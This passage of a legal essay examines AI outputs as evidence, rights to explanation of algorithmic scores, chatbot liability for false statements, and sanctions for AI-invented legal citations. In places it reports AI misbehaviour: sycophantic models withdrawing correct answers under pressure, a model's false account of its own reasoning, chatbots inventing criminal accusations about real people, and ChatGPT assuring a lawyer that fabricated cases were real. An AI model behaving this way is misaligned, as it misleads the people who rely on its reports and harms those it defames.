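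This method can miss the influence of two details when either would be enough to produce the answer. For example, the police file that a chatbot read before naming Martin, the neighbour, as a burglar might mention both an old conviction and a debt. If either would be enough for the chatbot to pick him, removing only one changes nothing, and each looks irrelevant. The expert would have to remove both. A long file has too many combinations of details to test them all, so somebody has to guess which ones matter.

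Changing one detail can also unintentionally change others. If an expert replaces Martin's address to see whether his neighbourhood counted against him, the new address may put him further from the burglary, which would be a good reason for the chatbot to name someone else.

### Known cases and internal activity

A court needs a validation study to learn whether a model is usually right, because rerunning the model or changing the prompt doesn't show this. Such a study would have been easy in *Weber*, where an expert could have used published returns to calculate the right total for hundreds of funds and periods. For enhanced video, a tester could take sharp footage, blur and shrink it until it resembles the bystander's recording in *Puloka*, run it through the program and compare the result with the original. If the program often added objects or changed the position of a hand, the court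 would know not to trust such details. The defence in *Puloka* offered no such tests.

For a chatbot, the test questions should resemble the ones people asked. A model that calculates well from a clear question may do badly when the question also contains the answer the client wants, so a low error rate on neutral questions would have been little help to 3M. Even well-designed tests can only show how often the model errs on similar cases and can't establish whether it erred in this one.

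Looking inside the model could in principle provide that missing information. In the addition example, tracing the model's internal activity revealed that its explanation was false. But Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were far shorter than an expert's report. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the vendors of the leading models do not release. A trace might show that a model relied on the name 3M, but a court would still need to know whether the name had led it to a relevant fact or merely to the answer the client wanted.

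### Is a model easier to examine than a person?

In some ways, a model is easier to question than a human witness. A witness remembers an earlier answer and may defend it out of pride, so an expert can't go back and test how a different wording would have changed it. An expert can start a new conversation with a model each time, with no memory of the last one carried over, and so can ask thousands of versions of a question and count the answers. Nisbett and Wilson needed many shoppers to discover that an item's position affected their choices, but a similar experiment would need only one model.

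Ordinary cross-examination is a poor way to question a model, because models tend to be sycophantic, producing what the user seems to want. If a lawyer presses a chatbot with "Are you sure?", it may withdraw a correct answer. A human witness may back down because the question has revived a memory, but a chatbot may do so because of the pressure alone. A controlled comparison of many runs is more informative than a single retraction under questioning.

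A human witness can also supply facts that nobody has written down. Under questioning, a bystander to the shooting might remember that a van blocked the view. Topaz Video AI had only the ten seconds of footage and what it had learned from other videos, so thousands more runs would reveal nothing new about the shooting, though they would reveal a great deal about the program.

The advantage also disappears if nobody can recreate the original conditions. An expert who wants to reproduce a chatbot's answer needs the same version of the model, the whole conversation, the settings, and any web pages or files the chatbot used. The vendor may also have added instructions that the user never saw. Schopf could not repeat Ranson's check because Ranson had not kept the prompt. Schopf's three runs tested Copilot as it was that day, with a question he had written himself.

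Vendors regularly replace their models, sometimes under the same product name. Disputes can take years to reach trial, as the one over the 2020 explosion did, and by then the version an expert used may no longer be available. Tests of its replacement would not show how accurate the old version was.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Šekrst notes that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of the models it retires. An opposing party would still need Anthropic's cooperation to run an old model, and the weights do not include the web pages a chatbot retrieved or the instructions supplied with the user's question. An expert who expects a challenge could instead use a model with downloadable weights and save a copy with the software, the settings and every prompt. The other side could then rerun the analysis years later without the vendor's help.

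## What explanation is owed to a person judged by an algorithm?

Charles Ranson had to answer questions about Copilot because he testified at a hearing. When a program's score affects someone's sentence, job, loan or benefits, there may be no witness to question. An official or a company acts on the score, and the person may learn only the result. How much more that person is entitled to know depends on where they live, the kind of decision, and how heavily the decision-maker relied on the score.

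### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing an offender with a group of people whose histories are known. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

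Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept secret how it weighted the factors. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this secrecy had not denied Loomis due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He had received the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12 times). He could therefore correct any wrong answers and argue that the scores were misleading.

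This let Loomis check what went into the program, but not how the program used it. Even a person who finds a wrong answer may be unable to prove that it mattered without knowing how much weight the program gives each answer. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described such a case in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner denied parole, found a mistake in his COMPAS assessment but could not show how much it had affected his score.

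The judges in *Loomis* knew little more about COMPAS than the defendant did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court restricted how judges could use the scores rather than requiring disclosure. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must warn judges that the weights are secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals. They must also say that some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

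These restrictions are hard to apply consistently. The court approved using scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is difficult to reconcile with its rule that a score may not determine who goes there. The sentencing judge said that COMPAS had only reinforced his view and that Loomis's sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so the score partly repeated that evidence.

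### Teachers who could not check their ratings

A group of Houston teachers had more success the following year. Between 2011 and 2015, their school district rated many teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared how much the test scores of a teacher's students grew with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much chance might have affected it. A teacher who scored below −2 was "well below" average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

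Even if the program worked as intended, some perfectly average teachers would score below −2 through bad luck. If chance variation follows a bell curve, this would happen to about 23 in every 1,000 of them each year.

The legal dispute was about a different risk, that the program had miscalculated a score. SAS kept the program secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than any individual teacher. The district also told teachers that correcting one score would require paying to rerun the entire analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. A teacher therefore could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

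In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that this procedure was unfair. He relied on an earlier appeal by two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested. He did not think SAS had to reveal its trade secrets. If a public body makes important decisions with a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

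Smith dismissed the claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The remaining claim never reached trial. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district settled by agreeing to stop using EVAAS and to pay $237,000 in legal fees.

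### Why the cases came out differently

Neither Loomis nor the teachers could check how their scores were calculated, so secrecy alone does not explain why the cases ended differently. The main difference was that the scores mattered more in Houston. Loomis's judge said the score had made no difference, whereas Houston used its scores to define which teachers were ineffective. Smith said it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard them.

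Loomis could also verify the facts about himself that went into his score, while a teacher's score depended on the results of students she had never taught. The teachers needed only enough evidence to justify a trial, but Loomis was appealing his sentence and had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on something improper.

Basing the explanation owed on how important the score was to the decision creates a loophole. An official who calls a score one factor among several may owe the person less explanation, even if the score decided the outcome. Someone facing prison could then have less opportunity to challenge a score than someone facing dismissal.

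### The European right to an explanation

The score's role also matters under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to their own data and, at least for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

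After a bank rejected an applicant, the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the woman her score and a general account of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision. The German court hearing her case saw that this argument would leave nobody to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

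The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in what another company does. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The court explained what counts as meaningful information in a later case about an Austrian customer, identified only as CK. A phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

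In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible enough for her to understand and contest the result. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

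A company that calls its methods a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did, must still give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This approach resembles the protective orders that American courts use for source code, except that the person may never see the protected material.

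### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a bank employee genuinely weighs a score against other evidence, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to the decision. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* covers many such cases because it applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them. High-risk uses include some in employment, credit assessment and public benefits. The person affected can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

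The starting date of this right is uncertain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, shortly before most of the Act was due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment delayed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the uses Article 86 covers. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On that reading, the right has applied since August.

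A bank could reply that the Act's rule for classifying systems as high-risk does not yet apply, so Article 86 covers nothing until December 2027. The delay also applies to the developer's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output. A bank that buys its scores from another company might therefore owe an explanation it cannot supply, much the same problem as in *SCHUFA*.

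### One refused loan, explained four ways

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, lenders must tell a rejected applicant the specific, principal reasons. They can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary on the rule does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and it suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

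To see what different explanations can reveal, suppose a lender calculates a score like this:

score = 600 + 4 × years of credit history − 40 × recent missed payments − 2 × percentage of credit limit in use

The lender lends to anyone who scores at least 540. Nadia has ten years of credit history, missed one payment and uses 25 per cent of her limit. Her score should be 600 + 40 − 40 − 50 = 550, enough for the loan. But two credit agencies reported the same missed payment, and the program counted it twice. It gave her 510, and the lender refused.

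| Kind of explanation | What the lender tells Nadia | Can she find the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | The score depends on credit history, missed payments and credit use | No |
| Main factors | Missed payments and credit use lowered her score most | Only if the lender adds that it counted two missed payments |
| Smallest change | She would have got the loan if she had used 10 per cent of her limit | No, although a different change would have revealed it |
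| Full model | The formula and the pass mark | Yes, because she can work out that she should have scored 550 |

The smallest-change explanation is correct, and useful if Nadia wants to reapply. But it could lead her to pay down her cards when she should be disputing the record. The lender could equally have told her that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, and she would have seen the mistake at once. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the lender compares a missed payment with a percentage point of credit use, so the lender has some freedom to choose which explanation to give.

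Nadia's best chance of finding the mistake easily is to see the values the program used. In Europe she can ask for her data under Article 15, and the Court of Justice of the European Union treated that right as separate from the right to an explanation. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy of a credit report that contributed to a refusal. The report may show the duplicate, but it will not show whether the lender counted it twice.

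Showing people the values an algorithm used to judge them is not enough if the mistake is in the calculation. In Arkansas, a program cut the hours of home care that the state provided to some disabled people. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that a lawsuit exposed errors in how the program handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. Because those errors were in the code, a patient whose file was accurate could not have found them from a list of main factors.

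None of the four explanations would reveal another kind of error. Suppose the program works as the lender intended, but borrowers who miss one payment are hardly more likely to default than anyone else, so deducting 40 points is unjustified. Nadia could not discover this by studying the formula. Someone would have to compare the scores of many borrowers with their later repayments, as in the validation studies that courts have considered for DNA software.

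### Should important decisions require an interpretable model?

Nadia can use the full model because it has only three factors. A lender might instead combine thousands of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and no applicant could follow the calculation. The lender could then use a second, simpler program to estimate which factors mattered. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If the simpler program matched the complex model in every case, the lender could use it instead. If it matched in only 90 per cent of cases, one applicant in ten would receive an explanation that did not fit the decision.

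Brandon Garrett and Rudin applied the argument to criminal justice in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They argue that governments should use models that judges, lawyers and jurors can understand, and should have to justify any exception. This requirement would go much further than the warnings in *Loomis* or the disclosure of source code.

Other scholars think that accuracy matters more, or that an explanation can be useful without revealing the whole model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors have long prescribed drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. He argues that careful testing is a better safeguard than a plausible theory. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people the smallest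 change that would have led to a different decision, partly because people could act on this without learning how the algorithm works or obtaining a company's secrets.

London's comparison works well for deciding whether a model is good enough to use at all, but less well for a person who thinks the model got their own case wrong. A drug trial can show that a treatment helps most patients, and a patient who reacts badly can usually stop taking it. A prisoner or rejected applicant may have no similar way to escape a model's decision.

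### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

For decisions based on a modest number of recorded facts, using a simpler method that can be explained seems to sacrifice little accuracy. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simpler methods on about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They reported that COMPAS correctly predicted whether people would be arrested again about 65 per cent of the time, while a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time. Abrahamson had cited a study in *Loomis* in which a model with four factors did as well as COMPAS.

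These results make it hard to defend COMPAS's secrecy on grounds of accuracy. But COMPAS is not necessarily complex, so they do not show that simple models always match complex ones. A better test would compare an interpretable model with a strong black box on the same data. Rich Caruana and colleagues did this for pneumonia patients in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their interpretable model predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

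The pneumonia model also rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more intensively. An accuracy figure would have hidden this problem, since the prediction was accurate for the records it came from. But the prediction would have failed once doctors acted on it, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered those patients.

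Models that process photographs, speech and free text are harder to interpret because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show which parts of an image resemble parts of known examples, but the most capable language models remain too complex for anyone to follow. A lender could ask a language model to write out its reasons, but its explanation may omit the factors that determined the answer. For most loans and risk scores, the lender or court could avoid this problem by using a simpler model.

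People can understand how a model works and still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested this with predictions of New York apartment prices. People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at working out what it would predict than people who saw only its predictions. But they were worse at spotting some of its large errors, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Nadia would study the formula with a particular suspicion in mind, but an employee who reviews hundreds of loans might not.

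### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The GDPR's right to human intervention is valuable only if the reviewer can tell when the machine is wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only about 20 per cent when the suggestions were wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

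Reviewers sometimes resist incorrect scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused child-welfare software to show the wrong risk scores to staff who were deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could judge the score against other information they had about each family.

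Human review improves a program's accuracy only if more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong, so frequent disagreement with the program is not evidence of good review. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with assessments such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer reverses ten decisions at random. On average, the reviewer will reverse eight correct decisions and two wrong ones, leaving 74 correct.

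Many judges do not reach that standard. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined bail decisions in a large American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm did not have.

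The information a reviewer can see is therefore as important as the power to change the decision. An employee who sees only Nadia's score of 510 has little reason to question it. If the lender also showed the employee the two agencies' reports, which list the same date and amount for the missed payment, the employee could easily spot the duplicate.

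## Who is liable for false statements by a chatbot?

Nobody at a company reads a chatbot's answer before the customer does, whereas an employee at Nadia's bank can at least look at her file before the bank refuses the loan. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

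In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

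Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. He showed his calculations, so anyone can check them. Two of the additions are wrong, and the damages would have been $670.88 without those errors.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who is owed a duty of care and reasonably relies on it. Rivers had no evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline supplied none, but still found that it had been careless. In practice, this comes close to making a company responsible for whatever its chatbot tells customers. But the decision does not bind other courts. In a message to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

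### Why defamation is harder

Moffatt was a customer and had a screenshot of what the chatbot said. Defamation is a false statement about a person, made to someone else, that damages the person's reputation, so the victim may have no dealings with the company and may never see the statement.

American law also requires proof of fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person must generally prove at least negligence. If a newspaper publishes a false accusation, lawyers can ask the reporter about her sources and the editor about his doubts. But nobody at an AI company composed a chatbot's sentence or read it before the user did, so nobody there had any belief about whether it was true.

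In May 2023, a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him in May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes "three independent reasons" for the ruling.

First, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains, Cason asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have concluded. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, and Riehl admitted that he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Second, Cason found no proof of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes invented things, but he had no evidence that anyone there knew this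 particular answer would probably be false. Finally, he could not show he was entitled to damages.

*Walters* is a weak precedent for companies whose chatbots do more harm, because the claim in that case reached only Riehl, who was sceptical, soon checked it and never published it.

### The cases against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of a false claim in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. The company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read through Google that the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but there had been no such lawsuit. Wolf River says that none of the web pages Google cited contained the claim.

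The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a Wolf River customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive said the AI's claim was false. Wolf River puts its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. According to the blog, its case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to financial losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late. The ruling did not address whether Google was liable.

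The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and he sued Google that October. He listed 22 statements from Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record, and Google did not claim that any were true.

In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck said he had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements at issue. Adams reasoned that if the letters identified the same falsehoods and the people responsible did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. She had not seen the letters, but Delaware lets a case proceed at this stage if success is possible, even if it isn't probable.

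A public figure who sues an organisation must eventually prove that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with malice. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers did not show what its engineers knew. Adams would not rule out that the lawyers were among those responsible, since managing an AI tool is "a team effort". Starbuck will still have to prove that someone on that team knew the statements were false or deliberately avoided finding out.

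Adams also let Starbuck rely, for now, on two supposed admissions in the output of Google's AI: that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, and that its makers had given it a bias against people like him. These are poor evidence for the same reason as Copilot's output saying it was reliable, because a model can generate such statements whether or not they are true. Google's records should be better evidence on both points.

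A complaint may not stop the false statements, as another case shows. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says that Google told users in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges in his lawsuit that Google privately apologised, but that an AI Overview again said he was serving a life sentence in June 2026 and another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July. Keene says he never sold guns. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint in October.

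### Google's own words

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich went further and held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, which it treated as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under shifting names. When the publisher's side complained, Google directed them to an online form and then asked for more information.

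PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's main reasons: the summaries use their own wording, they contain claims found in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. The court barred Google from repeating the statements and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The injunction is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, ASIS International reports.

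The Munich court did not have to decide who knew what, because German law does not require fault for an order to stop making a false statement. A claim for damages would normally require at least negligence. Wolf River wants compensation for lost contracts, so the Munich reasoning would only partly help it.

In the United States too, liability depends partly on whose words they are. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can usually sue the user but not Facebook. Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content it helps to create. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why the statute does not cover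 AI-generated content, and Google did not rely on it in its motion against Starbuck. Google would have a better claim to immunity if an Overview had only quoted a false newspaper story.

### Does a warning help?

Google has relied more on its warnings. In Keene's case it argued that the disclaimers attached to AI Overviews would keep ordinary users from taking the overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but the Munich court did not accept one as an excuse. Adams thought it was too early to decide because she did not know what warning each reader had seen.

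A general warning that AI can make mistakes does little to help a reader judge a particular statement. Suppose 95 per cent of a chatbot's claims about lawsuits are true. A homeowner who knows this and reads that the attorney general has sued a contractor should still think the claim is 95 per cent likely to be true, and would be sensible to hire someone else. The contractor would therefore lose the job over a false claim even though the warning was accurate.

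A specific warning is more useful than a general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. If the chatbot said "I could not open this document" before summarising it, a reasonable reader would ignore the summary. Software could also check whether the linked pages mention the lawsuit and withhold the accusation if they do not. A company that can do this has less reason to rely on the disclaimer.

### Four tests of fault

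Courts could ask whether the company knew of the falsehood after a complaint, failed to correct it, or designed the system carelessly. Or they could hold the company liable, regardless of fault, for what it publishes.

To see how the tests differ, suppose a chatbot tells a user on 1 March that a dentist, Dr Rao, has lost her licence. Dr Rao complains on 10 March. On 20 March the chatbot repeats the claim to one of her patients, and on 1 April it tells another patient that police have charged Dr Rao with assault. Both claims are false.

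| Test | 1 March: first claim | 20 March: same claim | 1 April: new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge after a complaint | Not liable | Liable if the people responsible knew it was false | Probably not liable, because nobody had reported this claim |
| Failure to correct | Not liable | Liable if a reasonable correction would have prevented it | Liable only if the same correction would have prevented this too |
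| Careless design | Liable if reasonable precautions would have prevented it | Same | Same |
| Strict responsibility | Liable | Liable | Liable |

*Knowledge after a complaint* is the easiest test to fit into existing American law, and a dated email can be strong evidence that the company knew. The test also spares companies liability for errors they could not have noticed. But Rao has to discover a statement made in somebody else's private conversation, and she gets nothing for patients she lost before then. The company may also be unable to tell whether she is right. If it believes every complaint, a dentist who really has lost her licence can suppress the truth.

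*Failure to correct* focuses on what the company did. Rao's lawyer could ask the chatbot about her a thousand times and count how often the claim came back. Correcting the claim is hard because a language model has no entry for Rao that an engineer can delete. A company can instead use a crude filter to block a name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT cut off answers that included certain names, among them Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter protects Hood, but it also stops the chatbot from saying anything true about him or about anyone else with his name.

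*Careless design* would cover Rao's first loss as well as later ones, and it gives developers a reason to prevent errors before anyone complains. But one false answer doesn't prove carelessness, since every model makes mistakes. Claimants need to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which is difficult without the developer's test results. A common way to judge a precaution is to compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. If checking accusations against their cited sources cost $2 million a year and prevented 500 false accusations, omitting the check would be careless if each false accusation caused more than $4,000 of harm on average. Wolf River says a single cancelled contract was worth $150,000.

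*Strict responsibility* has a long history. In 1908 an English newspaper printed a comic story about an invented churchwarden, Artemus Jones, who was in France with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister with that name sued and won £1,750, although the newspaper said it had never heard of him. The country's highest court upheld the award in December 1909. The argument for applying this rule to chatbots is that the company chose to generate the text, profits from it, and can spread the cost of errors across its users, while Rao cannot.

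Holding companies liable without fault might lead them to stop their chatbots from discussing real people's misconduct at all, including misconduct that voters or patients ought to know about. The US Supreme Court has also ruled out defamation damages without fault, at least on subjects of public concern.

The objection to strict liability is much weaker when the victim wants only an order to stop, because withdrawing a false statement does a company little harm. When a private person seeks damages, the fairest test seems to be whether the developer designed the system carelessly, provided courts make developers disclose how often their systems invent accusations and what they did about it. Public figures in America must prove more than negligence, so evidence of complaints to the developer will probably remain decisive in their cases.

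### Making a lawyer vouch

Courts require a lawyer to vouch for an AI-written legal filing before a judge relies on it. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support in the law.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Their client, a passenger, had sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research. When he asked whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers handed in text that ChatGPT had made up. Castel faulted them for failing to check the cases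 and for standing by them after others had raised doubts, but he had no objection to lawyers using AI.

English judges dealt with two similar cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. She denied using AI, but the court thought she had either used it without checking the output or deliberately included false citations. In the other, 18 of 45 citations did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI. Dame Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, said it was extraordinary for a lawyer to depend on the client for the accuracy of legal research. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

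The number of cases has grown anyway. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of them, had counted more than 500 worldwide by November 2025. In September 2026, the misuse of AI was still among the main topics at a meeting of American judicial leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

A rise in the number of filings that cite invented cases does not prove that sanctions have no effect. Lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, and opponents now look for invented cases. If AI use had grown tenfold and the number of such filings fivefold, the rate of errors would have halved. To measure the effect of sanctions, researchers would need to know how many filings involved AI, which courts do not generally record.

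Small fines may not deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs, though. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours, worth $600, and a lawyer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an unchecked brief contains a fake case that somebody will notice. A $5,000 fine then has an expected cost of only $50. The fine would have to exceed $60,000 for checking to save the lawyer money. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not working. She removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the state bar, sanctions that are likely to cost a lawyer much more than $5,000.

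Even a severe penalty will not deter people who do not know they are taking a risk. Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. Many of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, so they had no law licence to lose. Courts could help both groups by automatically comparing the citations in each filing with a legal database. That would catch invented cases, but not real cases that the filing misdescribes.

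### What is a signature worth?

Requiring a lawyer's signature is reasonable because a lawyer can check a citation. The lawyer can look up the decision in the law reports to confirm that it exists, then read it to see whether it supports the argument. This does not require knowing how ChatGPT works or relying on ChatGPT to confirm the citation.

Other outputs are much harder to check. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to sign a program's estimate that a patient has a 12 per cent risk of a stroke. The doctor can confirm the patient's age and blood pressure, but has no independent way to tell whether 12 per cent is right, so signing to certify the figure would give false confidence. The doctor could usefully certify instead that they checked the patient's details and that the hospital has validated this version of the program on similar patients, because the doctor can establish both facts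 and somebody else can verify them.

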